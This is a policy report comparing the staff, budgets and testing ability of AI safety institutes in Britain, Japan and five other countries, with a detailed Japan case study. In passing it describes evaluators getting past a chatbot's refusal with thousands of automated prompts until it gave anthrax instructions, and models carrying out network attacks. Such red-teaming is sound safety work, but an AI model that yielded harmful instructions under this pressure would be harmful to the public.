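# AI safety institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India: staff, budgets and testing ability compared with the UK model

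## What the UK built, and the six institutes that followed

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own that month. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India and France followed between February 2024 and January 2025, most of them with far less money. Some of these six have hired people who can test AI models, while others have remained small offices that mainly write guidance and coordinate other bodies' work. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is the usual point of comparison because it came first and is still one of the largest and best-funded bodies of its kind.

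### Institutes and evaluations

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) focuses on institutes that were government bodies with technical staff, a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They did research, helped to develop standards, and worked with companies and other governments. Evaluations were central to all of this work.

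An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what harm it could enable, or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026, for example, the UK institute tested whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A skilled human hacker usually needs 20 hours to do this. The models could do it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

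One such result can warn network defenders, and comparable results for many models also let a government follow a trend. The AI Security Institute has compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which users reach only through the developer. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap gives a government a rough idea of how long a dangerous skill will stay behind a company's safeguards before anyone can download it.

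Evaluators are the staff who design or run these tests. They mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An institute's staff also includes people who work on policy, liaison and administration.

An institute without regulatory power cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. When the British evaluators find a weakness, they report it to the developer, who decides what to do.

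### From taskforce to the Prime Minister's office

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to bring together its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The institute already had a budget and a core of researchers when it opened.

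In February 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening the Japanese institute, interpreted the change as a shift of emphasis from general qualities such as transparency and robustness to the use of AI in cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter that month that risks might also come "from the models themselves", not just from people who misuse them.

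Official sources disagree about which part of government the institute now belongs to. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up, dividing its functions among other departments. The government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* reported the same. But according to Computer Weekly, a minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that the institute would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's own website still lists it under the old department.

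The website is out of date, since that department no longer exists. The other two answers are nearly the same, because the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is a new body that combines No. 10 (the Prime Minister's staff) with the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the Prime Minister. Whichever is exactly right, the institute has moved from its old department to the centre of government.

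### How many people, how much money

Published counts of the UK AI Security Institute's staff differ by a factor of two. Japan's Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people as of September 2025, 90 of them specialists, with a target of 300. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke as AI minister of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff, since it is unlikely that half the staff left in eight months. A fair estimate for late 2026 is 200 or more staff, a little over 100 of them technical.

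If that is right, the technical staff has grown slowly, from 90 in September 2025 to more than 100, though that second figure is a minimum and the true growth could be larger. But The New York Times also described recruitment as a challenge for the institute, and a lack of money is not the obvious explanation.

The institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year, the last firm annual figure available. Larger published figures cover several years. The New York Times reported £360 million of government money without giving a period; at £66 million a year, that would last about five and a half years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) listed among the measures in the Budget four days later. Neither source gives the number of years the money covers. It would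 nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by a little under half if spread over four.

All these sums are what governments have announced. What an institute has actually spent on salaries, computing time and grants can lag behind by years. Governments publicise announcements but report spending in their accounts, so comparisons between institutes tend to rest on announced sums. This makes an institute look better funded than it is when its government has promised a large sum over a long period and has barely begun to pay it.

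### The ingredients of the UK model

The institute credits its speed to funding, computing power, access to models and backing from No. 10. Outsiders tend to add pay. In December 2025, for example, a committee of Japan's governing party used the British institute as its benchmark and asked that the Japanese one be free to pay more than civil service salaries. The evidence for these five factors varies considerably in quality.

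The UK institute's budget is better documented than its staff or testing ability. Besides salaries, it pays for outside research, and the institute says it can direct more than £15 million in grants to that work.

The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest before the company's value rose enormously. These people did not join for the salary, but the pay scale may still have made the move affordable for some. Nobody has shown how many would have joined for less, which a poorer institute would need to know.

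The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. That figure is for the programmes as a whole, and the institute gives no figure for its own share. Priority access is still worth having, because large-scale testing means running models many thousands of times. In front of a reporter, four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

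The institute needs developers' consent to access unreleased models. A minister told the Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September 2026, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute claims privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

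Most of the evidence that the institute has backing from the top concerns who holds which post. Sunak traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She then stepped back from both full-time jobs and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November the two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to the Prime Minister, and No. 10 published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has also kept its funding under three prime ministers and through a change of governing party, which is perhaps stronger evidence than any of these.

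The UK assembled all five ingredients at about the same time, so its record alone cannot show which of them mattered. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, offers a partial check. Japan's Cabinet Office lists its 2024 budget as US$10 million and its staff as about 30, but also lists agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. A large budget is therefore not strictly necessary for access. But the American institute deals with companies from its own country, an advantage the South Korean and Canadian institutes lack.

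### The six that followed

Interest in copying the UK model has, if anything, grown. After the UK institute tested Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The six countries below had chosen their approach well before then.

| Country | Founded | Host body | Money announced |
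|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | US$37 million for the centre in 2022 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal ministry | C$50 million in April 2024 |
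| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | – |
| France | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprises | Unclear |

The funding figures for Singapore and Canada come from a survey by Araujo and colleagues, which lists French funding as unclear and predates the Korean and Indian institutes. Japan's figure comes from its Cabinet Office.

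The figures in the last column are hard to compare. Singapore's money was for research on digital trust and dates from two years before the government designated the centre as its AI safety institute. Canada announced its C$50 million seven months before its institute opened. Japan's ¥380 million came from a supplementary budget, which a government adds during the fiscal year and need not repeat in the next. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound, it is worth £1.9 million, roughly a thirty-fifth of one year of British funding. The ratio is crude because the Japanese institute may have had other funding, though probably not enough to close the gap.

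The founding dates also need caution, because "founded" can mean that a government opened a new office, as in Canada, or that it gave a new title to an existing laboratory, as in Singapore. An existing laboratory has staff from its first day as an institute, though they may not be suited to the new work.

Araujo and colleagues drew the line between generations differently, in a way that is sensible for a history of the idea. They put Japan in a "first wave" with the UK and the US, on the grounds that the process leading to the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced all three and that all three had mandates centred on safety evaluations. They thought France might start a second wave, with more weight on innovation and the benefits of AI.

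In a comparison of resources, Japan belongs with the later five. It founded a small institute after the British and American announcements, partly in response to them. Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also held posts elsewhere, and concluded that the institute had not been able to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. A mandate to evaluate is therefore weak evidence that an institute is doing so. In this report, "second wave" covers all six countries in the table. It refers only to when they founded their institutes and does not imply that they care more about innovation than the UK does.

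Japan's Cabinet Office sorts the institutes a third way, by method. It describes a British and American model, in which the state builds its own testing ability, and a model for Singapore, Canada and South Korea, in which the institute relies on open-source tools and the research community. It places France under the European Union, which emphasizes law and enforcing market rules, and leaves out India. The scheme is useful for showing what each government was trying to do. It was also part of an argument for a Japanese model that would combine the best of the others, which may explain why the types look so neat.

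### Four levels of testing ability

An institute's title and mandate reveal little about what its staff can do with a model. A scale with four levels makes the comparison more concrete:

1. The institute writes guidance, for example on how a company should attack its own AI system to find weaknesses.
2. It tests released models with tools that others built.
3. It builds and runs its own tests.
4. It tests frontier models before release.

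Each step between levels requires something different. An institute can move from guidance to basic testing fairly cheaply because others give their tools away. The British institute, for example, lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect. Building new tests takes computing power and evaluators who know both AI and the field in question, such as biology or network security. The anthrax exercise, with its custom algorithm, is level 3 work. To reach level 4, an institute also needs pre-release access, which is a developer's permission to test a model before the public can use it. Speed also starts to matter at this level. The UK institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model.

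An institute's level depends on what it has done, not on its plans, signed agreements or mandate. Joint testing exercises are harder to classify. In these, several members of the international network of institutes (launched in 2024 and called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025) test the same models together. An institute that contributes its own test is working at level 3, and one that only runs a partner's test on a released model is at level 2.

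An institute that stays at level 1 is often a coordinating office, which mainly convenes other bodies, issues guidance and represents its country abroad, with few or no evaluators of its own. Total headcount is a poor guide to testing ability, since an office of 30 people with 20 evaluators can do more testing than one of 100 people who organise meetings and draft guidelines. Even in the UK, specialists made up fewer than half the staff in September 2025. Japan's 31 staff included people with second jobs at their home institutions. Other institutes use secondments, which are temporary postings from a ministry, agency or laboratory, so their headcount rises quickly and falls again when the postings end.

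Hub-and-spoke institutes, in which a small central office assigns work to universities, laboratories or companies, are the hardest to classify. The office may employ no evaluators while a university has a dozen working on its behalf. Those evaluators add to what the country can test, and the office deserves some credit for organising them. But they work for another employer and usually have other projects, so when a developer offers access to a model for a few days before release, the office has to ask whether they are free.

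## Three views of what an institute with less money can do

There are three views of what an institute should do if its government cannot spend £66 million a year on it. The first is that testing takes in-house experts and computing, so an institute must grow towards the British scale or remain an adviser. The second is that a small institute should coordinate existing laboratories, specialise, and exchange tests with other countries. The third is that access to models, hiring rules and political backing matter more than money.

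Most writers hold more than one of these views. Much of the recent argument comes from Germany, whose National Security Council decided in June 2026 to set up an institute. Germany is not one of the six second-wave countries, but participants in its debate could use the records of earlier institutes as evidence.

### The size view

The argument for a large institute starts with the need for independent tests. A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, pointed out that state institutes have no such interest. It argued that governments need in-house capacity for research, testing and guidance because AI develops so fast. State institutes can also use national security information that developers lack, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. There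 may also be commercial reasons. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, argued that national testing capacity could help India counter burdensome regulation and make its rules compatible with those of other markets.

The next premise is that such tests need people with scarce skills and secure computers. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, estimates that these would cost at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. The money would pay for competitive salaries and the infrastructure to test models on equal terms with their developers.

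In this view, skill then brings access to models. Bitkom argued that developers volunteer unreleased models to the British institute because they benefit from its competence, which its conference papers and a study in *Science* have made visible. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from another think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, offers some direct support. Some developers had told the think tank's researchers that they worked with the British institute because it "did the best work", not because it was first. If so, an institute with little money cannot hire good evaluators, so developers do not offer it new models, which makes it even less attractive to good evaluators. Japan's Cabinet Office similarly blamed a shortage of staff and money for the fact that its own institute had produced only guides for companies.

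The argument for having some evaluators is much stronger than the argument for having as many as Britain. Bitkom's €75 million threshold is roughly the British budget converted into euros, and Bitkom did not derive it from a list of necessary tests and the staff to run them. The American institute secured its access agreements with far less money. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called the British institute the only well-resourced one, but credited the American and Singaporean institutes with partnerships with leading developers.

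Bitkom also wanted the government to release the money in stages, as the institute hired top people. That is a sensible precaution, but it implies that a large budget alone could buy very little.

### The sharing view

People all over the world use the same few frontier models. If British evaluators have established that a model can attack a corporate network, a Korean team that repeats the test learns little beyond whether the British result holds up. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) warned that an institute in every country might be a "wasteful duplication of resources", and suggested that regional institutes could represent many countries. The warning was about countries that might create an institute just to join the network, but the argument also applies to individual tests.

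Sharing software already costs little. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says several other national institutes use Inspect, the British testing framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper otherwise critical of the British institute, credits the free release of Inspect with spreading evaluation capacity to other countries. In April 2026 the British government also promised to publish best practice on evaluating models, Reuters reported.

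A small institute could then spend its own money on what others neglect. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that countries could divide the work by geography or theme. British evaluators have little reason to check whether a chatbot's safeguards hold in Tamil, or whether a model gives safe advice in a Japanese hospital. CSIS also wanted members of the network to use their comparative advantages, but in 2024 it thought it was too early to assign roles because most institutes were only months old. That objection is weaker now that the youngest of the six is nearly two years old. A division of labour might also suit companies. CEPA warned that competing national standards could subject them to overlapping evaluations.

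Results are much harder to share than software. Adan and colleagues thought that shared results could keep institutes well informed even if only some of them had access to models. But they also thought companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew the findings would be shared, and governments might withhold anything related to national security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, wrote that until Germany builds its own capacity, it depends on "what partner institutions abroad are willing to share". Partners can also leave, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the international network as frayed after the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing.

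Sharing test results also works only if somebody else keeps paying for the expensive tests. A government that uses results from elsewhere still needs people who can judge them. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, suggested that the German institute could advise authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. Only people who understand evaluations could do that. So even a country that relies on sharing needs a small team of evaluators, not only coordinators.

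### The conditions view

Pralle and colleagues argued that an institute's ability to use its money well depends on more than how much it receives. German rules generally prevent federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. SPRIND, a state-owned company that funds high-risk inventions, can make exceptions for compelling reasons and carry part of its federal money into later years. Pralle and colleagues recommended a similar company for the AI institute, because priorities in AI testing can change within months while budgets run for a year.

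Britain's AI Security Institute also needed flexibility in hiring. In 2024 it approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, about recruiting some of the most sought-after specialists in their fields, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other jobs follow the usual civil service nationality rules. A poorer government could copy the nationality exemption at little cost.

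An early comparison of the EU and American institutes supports this view. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law and represents the EU in the international network, started with €46.5 million. The Centre for Future Generations found that more than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit. The American institute, with US$10 million, had hired the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety 74 days into its setup. The budgets are not strictly comparable, because the AI Office also regulates a whole market, but a lack of money probably does not explain its slower start.

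The strongest evidence concerns access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take its access for granted. They recommended that it do more work that doesn't depend on access, such as helping British testing companies grow.

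Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes an earlier interruption that year. In June an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A bigger budget would not have protected an institute from either decision.

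Legal powers may not secure access to models. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, the EU's AI Office has legal guarantees of comprehensive access. Yet The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that in June 2026 the EU was still seeking frontier models for cybersecurity tests, and that nobody had officially confirmed a successful arrangement with Anthropic or OpenAI. Pralle and colleagues worried that developers would voluntarily share less with an institute housed inside a regulator, for fear that the regulator would use what they disclosed. But Wählisch thought an institute that relied on goodwill might soften its criticism of a company to protect future access.

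The conditions view is persuasive about testing unreleased models but less persuasive about work that requires less access. An institute does not usually need help from Washington to test a model that is already on sale. It needs evaluators and computing power, which cost money, and permission to pay high salaries does not help an institute that cannot afford them. The view is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain almost any failure by pointing to a missing condition.

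### The Cabinet Office's three types

The three types in the April 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Office differ in both aim and method. Britain and the United States test inside government to secure a technical advantage, which the plan describes in English as "Measurement Science and avoiding surprise". Singapore, Canada and South Korea use open tools and research communities to put AI to practical use, under the heading "Implementable Guidance and Leveraging the Research Ecosystem". The third type, for the EU, works through rules, and the plan mentions France only in brackets under it.

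The type that includes Britain and the United States loosely matches the size view, and the one that includes Singapore, Canada and South Korea loosely matches the sharing view. Several countries fit their type poorly.

France fits least well. The AI Office in Brussels, not the French institute, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Wählisch described the French body as a combination of four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. That makes its methods closer to those of Singapore, Canada and South Korea than to those of the AI Office. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues also noted that the French centre of the time seemed to focus mainly on evaluations.

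The British and American type is less self-contained than the scheme implies. Britain gives away its testing software and pays for outside research, and the American institute worked with a consortium of more than 200 organisations. Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it to find weaknesses) by September 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Red-teaming is direct testing, whatever tools the team used. Canada and South Korea are also an odd pair, since Canada's institute is an office in a ministry and South Korea's is part of a large research institute.

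A more serious problem is that the scheme leaves out money, so it cannot distinguish a government that prefers to work through open tools and outside researchers from one that would build a British-style institute if it could afford to. On the size view, governments adopt the sharing strategy when they are short of money, whereas on the sharing view it would be the right choice for most countries even if they had more.

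### Four questions on which the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about the six institutes. The table lists findings that would count against each one.

| Question | Against the size view | Against the sharing view | Against the conditions view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does money become testing ability, and how fast? | A well-funded institute still writes only guidance after two years, or a cheap one builds its own demanding tests | An institute that gets more money soon produces important tests that its partners could not have supplied | Testing improves soon after a budget increase, although hiring rules and political support have not changed |
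| Can existing laboratories stand in for an institute's own staff? | Outside laboratories run demanding tests for an office with few evaluators | Capable laboratories put their own projects first, and the office goes back to writing guidance | Laboratories with freedom to hire and strong political support still cannot do the tests because their grants are too small |
| Can shared tests stand in for national ones? | A government acts on another institute's results without repeating the test | Partners keep back the most important results, or the tests work badly in other languages and settings | Institutes without access to new models learn what they need from institutes that have it |
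| Does access follow capacity? | Developers turn away a highly capable institute or admit a much weaker one | Developers admit only institutes with large testing teams, and forbid them to pass on results | Developers admit institutes in order of skill, whatever their governments' relations with Washington |

For the question about money, the two years should be counted from when an institute can spend its budget, not from when a minister announces it. That limit is generous, since Bitkom credits the British institute with recruiting a team of leading researchers in eleven weeks. But hiring may have become harder since then. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023. Governments also tend to provide money, looser hiring rules and political attention at the same time, so any improvement in testing would fit both the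 size view and the conditions view. An institute that received only one of the three would be a much better test.

When an institute relies on outside laboratories, it matters who chose the work. A test that a university had already built for its own research shows that the country has some ability, but not that the institute can direct it. A laboratory putting aside another project to test a new model at the institute's request would be better evidence of that.

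How widely institutes should share tests probably depends on the risk. Sharing a test for bias in a chatbot's answers raises no security problem, but Adan and colleagues thought that methods for evaluating national security risks might be best shared only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. Canada exchanges intelligence with Britain and the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other five countries are not members. Canada may therefore learn more from its partners than India does, even if the two institutes have equally good evaluators.

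Access is the hardest of the four to judge, partly because it comes in several forms. *AI Safety Institutes* distinguishes black-box access, in which evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, in which they can also examine a model's internal workings. Developers also share unreleased models for reasons other than evaluation. Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could secure their own systems, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Early access of that kind is weak evidence that the recipients are good at testing.

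A developer's nationality also matters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. If Mistral opened its models to French evaluators, we still would not know whether Anthropic would do the same. Even if the institutes with the most skilled evaluators also had the most access, it would be unclear which led to the other, because evaluators get better by working on unreleased models.

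## Japan: a large budget increase after two years as a small office

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, called for an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened in February 2024. For nearly two years it was an office of about 30 people. In December 2025 a later prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, and the government budgeted ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute. The money came well before the staff, the legal changes or the testing, so Japan is a useful case in the dispute between the size view and the conditions view.

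### Thirty people and many supervisors

J-AISI's annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), describes the institute as a "virtual organization". Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). J-AISI (2026), an overview from July, lists twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies, including IPA, as participants. It also describes a council led by the Cabinet Office, which reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director, which assesses its projects.

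IPA also took on other duties in 2025, in cybersecurity, data infrastructure and financing for chip and AI companies, according to *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, a presentation by one of its executives (俣野, 2026). He warned that an organisation growing this way tends to split into silos.

The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher and also group chief data officer of Sompo, an insurance company. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, some of her 31 staff have second posts too, at IPA or the research institute RIKEN, so the institute has the equivalent of fewer than 31 full-time staff. In March they worked in six teams, averaging five people each. Most of the teams' listed duties were surveys, guides and coordination, and only the technology team's included "technical verification".

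The institute's best-documented funding in this period is ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. Japan's fiscal year starts in April, so this money came after the institute had opened, whereas the British taskforce had £100 million before it became an institute. Japan's Cabinet Office planned to use the money to survey AI safety work at home and abroad and to draw up evaluation methods. Divided among 31 people, it comes to about ¥12 million (£61,000) each, which might cover a specialist's salary but would leave very little for computing.

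The institute probably had some regular funding as well. The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*, a summary of AI spending in the fiscal 2025 budget, lists ¥600 million for AI safety across the government, with the institute as the central body. Even if the institute had received all of it, the two sums together would come to £4.9 million, about 7% of one year of British funding.

### Guides for companies, and one tool

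Most of what the institute published was advice for companies. Its two main guides, both revised in March 2025, cover what to check when evaluating an AI system and how to red-team one. The revised red-teaming guide includes detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype AI system. So the institute, or someone working for it, had red-teamed at least one real system, though not a frontier model.

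J-AISI lists many other publications from 2025 and early 2026, including a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, a guidebook on data quality and a method for responding to AI incidents. In March 2026 it added a handbook for chief AI officers, the executives who oversee a company's use of AI. The handbook covers procurement, training and audits, but not the technical details of models. The institute also helped run the study group that updates the government's AI guidelines for business, and members of its standards team did secretarial work for Japan's committees on international AI standards. More than 30 organisations joined its working group on robotics, healthcare, data quality and product assessment.

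That is a lot of work for 30 people, and companies may well have found it useful, but nearly all of it is writing guidance, which is level 1 work.

The main exception is a testing tool, which J-AISI released with its data sets as open-source software in September 2025. A company can use it to run the checks in the two guides on its own AI system, or adapt the code. J-AISI wrote that "we developed" the tool, but Japan's Cabinet Office, describing what appears to be the same tool, said J-AISI hired NEC, a Japanese technology company, and others to build software that automatically checks an AI system for harmful output, then released it under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, had also made a data set for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which J-AISI gave to other countries under its own name.

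The British institute also pays for outside research, so using contractors is not in itself a weakness. It matters more whether the institute's own staff can judge what a contractor delivers and use it on a new model. There is little sign that the Japanese staff had the time or equipment for this in 2025. They did begin asking for help with the next version, through a task force of about ten companies set up that October. The same month they began a project with outside organisations to build benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring AI systems. In its first months the project worked on designs and sample data.

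The institute also took part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts and signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluation in October 2025. Neither required it to have a testing programme of its own.

### The Cabinet Office's verdict

The April 2026 plan by Japan's Cabinet Office ends with a page of criticism of the institute that is unusually blunt for one part of a government writing about another. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute could not build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. It also found that the institute did not check AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's beliefs. The plan lists work the institute should do in future on whether new AI models could be seriously misused, but no work it had already done on this.

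The Cabinet Office had a stake in its verdict. The same plan discusses giving it formal joint authority over the institute, and a poor record under the existing arrangements strengthened the case for that. But the economy ministry, which already supervised the institute through IPA, also wrote in January 2026 that weak staffing and funding had left the institute without adequate safety and security functions. The institute's own report lists in-house evaluation as a future direction. All three agree, so the verdict is probably right.

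The Cabinet Office and J-AISI agree less about the cause. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. J-AISI also noted that it was much smaller than its British, American and EU counterparts, but most of the difficulties it listed were not about size. AI specialists were scarce everywhere, and limits on civil servants' pay made them harder to recruit. The organisations involved had different rules for handling information, and the many layers of governance made it hard to act quickly. More money could help with recruitment, but it would do much less about the information rules and the layers of governance.

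The Cabinet Office's remarks on the national laboratories are relevant to the sharing view. Japan had people who understood AI safety at several public research bodies, and the institute had partnership agreements with them. But it had not become what the Cabinet Office called their control tower, and only used results they had already produced. This is not surprising given the roles set out in the agreements. According to J-AISI's July overview, the partners do joint research, advise the institute and help spread information, but none of these roles lets the institute tell a laboratory to stop its current work and test a new model.

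Officials interviewed four of the laboratories in March 2026. The comments they recorded during that month's consultations included a request for a continuing forum where the partner bodies could speak frankly. After two years, the institute apparently still had no forum that satisfied them. Officials also recorded a question about how the country could preserve the variety of the laboratories' research while strengthening the whole system around the institute. Any hub-and-spoke institute faces this difficulty, because the more it directs a laboratory's work, the less time the laboratory has for the research that made it a useful partner.

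### Sixty, two hundred, one hundred

The government's first staffing target was modest. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December that a draft of Japan's first national AI plan called for "immediately" doubling the staff of roughly 30.

A week later a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) asked for much more. *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), its emergency proposal, used the British institute as the benchmark for the number and quality of staff, with 60 people as the first step. The committee wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to test frontier models before release. The institute would do this with help from other public agencies and companies at first, and later on its own. The committee also wanted it to get better at evaluating AI in cyberattacks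 and cyberdefence.

The same day, 19 December, Takaichi told the ministers responsible for AI and for the economy to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain, by bringing in people from industry, universities and every ministry. Four days later, the Cabinet adopted the national AI plan, which kept the more modest doubling.

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office turned these ambitions into a draft roadmap. The institute would have 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap gives no date for reaching the Prime Minister's figure of 200.

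Slower growth may be wise. A working group that discussed the plan in March heard advice to set priorities that fitted the institute's resources and timetable, and tripling its staff in three years would already be fast growth. Britain's institute is also growing, from about 200 staff towards a target of 300. If both institutes meet their targets, Japan's headcount will rise from about 15% of Britain's to a third, while the gap widens from about 170 people to 200.

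### Where the ¥8.8 billion goes

The new money comes from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. 内閣府 listed the institute's expansion that December as part of a ¥34.1 billion item that also appears to cover robotics and self-driving cars. The ¥8.8 billion is the amount that Japan's Cabinet Office later gave for strengthening the institute, and it has four main uses:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, which companies could also use
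- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision
- research and standards for robots that work alongside people, contracted to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), one of the partner laboratories
- a study of how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

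The last of these, described as a study, is the closest to what British evaluators do. The plan includes a test facility and computing power as aims, with no guarantee that the ¥8.8 billion will be enough to complete them.

Two plans from January 2026 show how parts of the money are distributed. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, covers benchmarks and tools for AI agents. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, which passes it to IPA as a grant, and IPA then hires companies. The companies have until March 2027 to deliver one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of the newest AI systems, three data sets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The benchmarks would cover subjects such as bias, leaks of information, healthcare, law, robotics and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get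 round a model's safeguards.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's grants for the robot research go to AIST as well as to IPA, and companies and universities do some of the work (経済産業省, *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業*, 2026).

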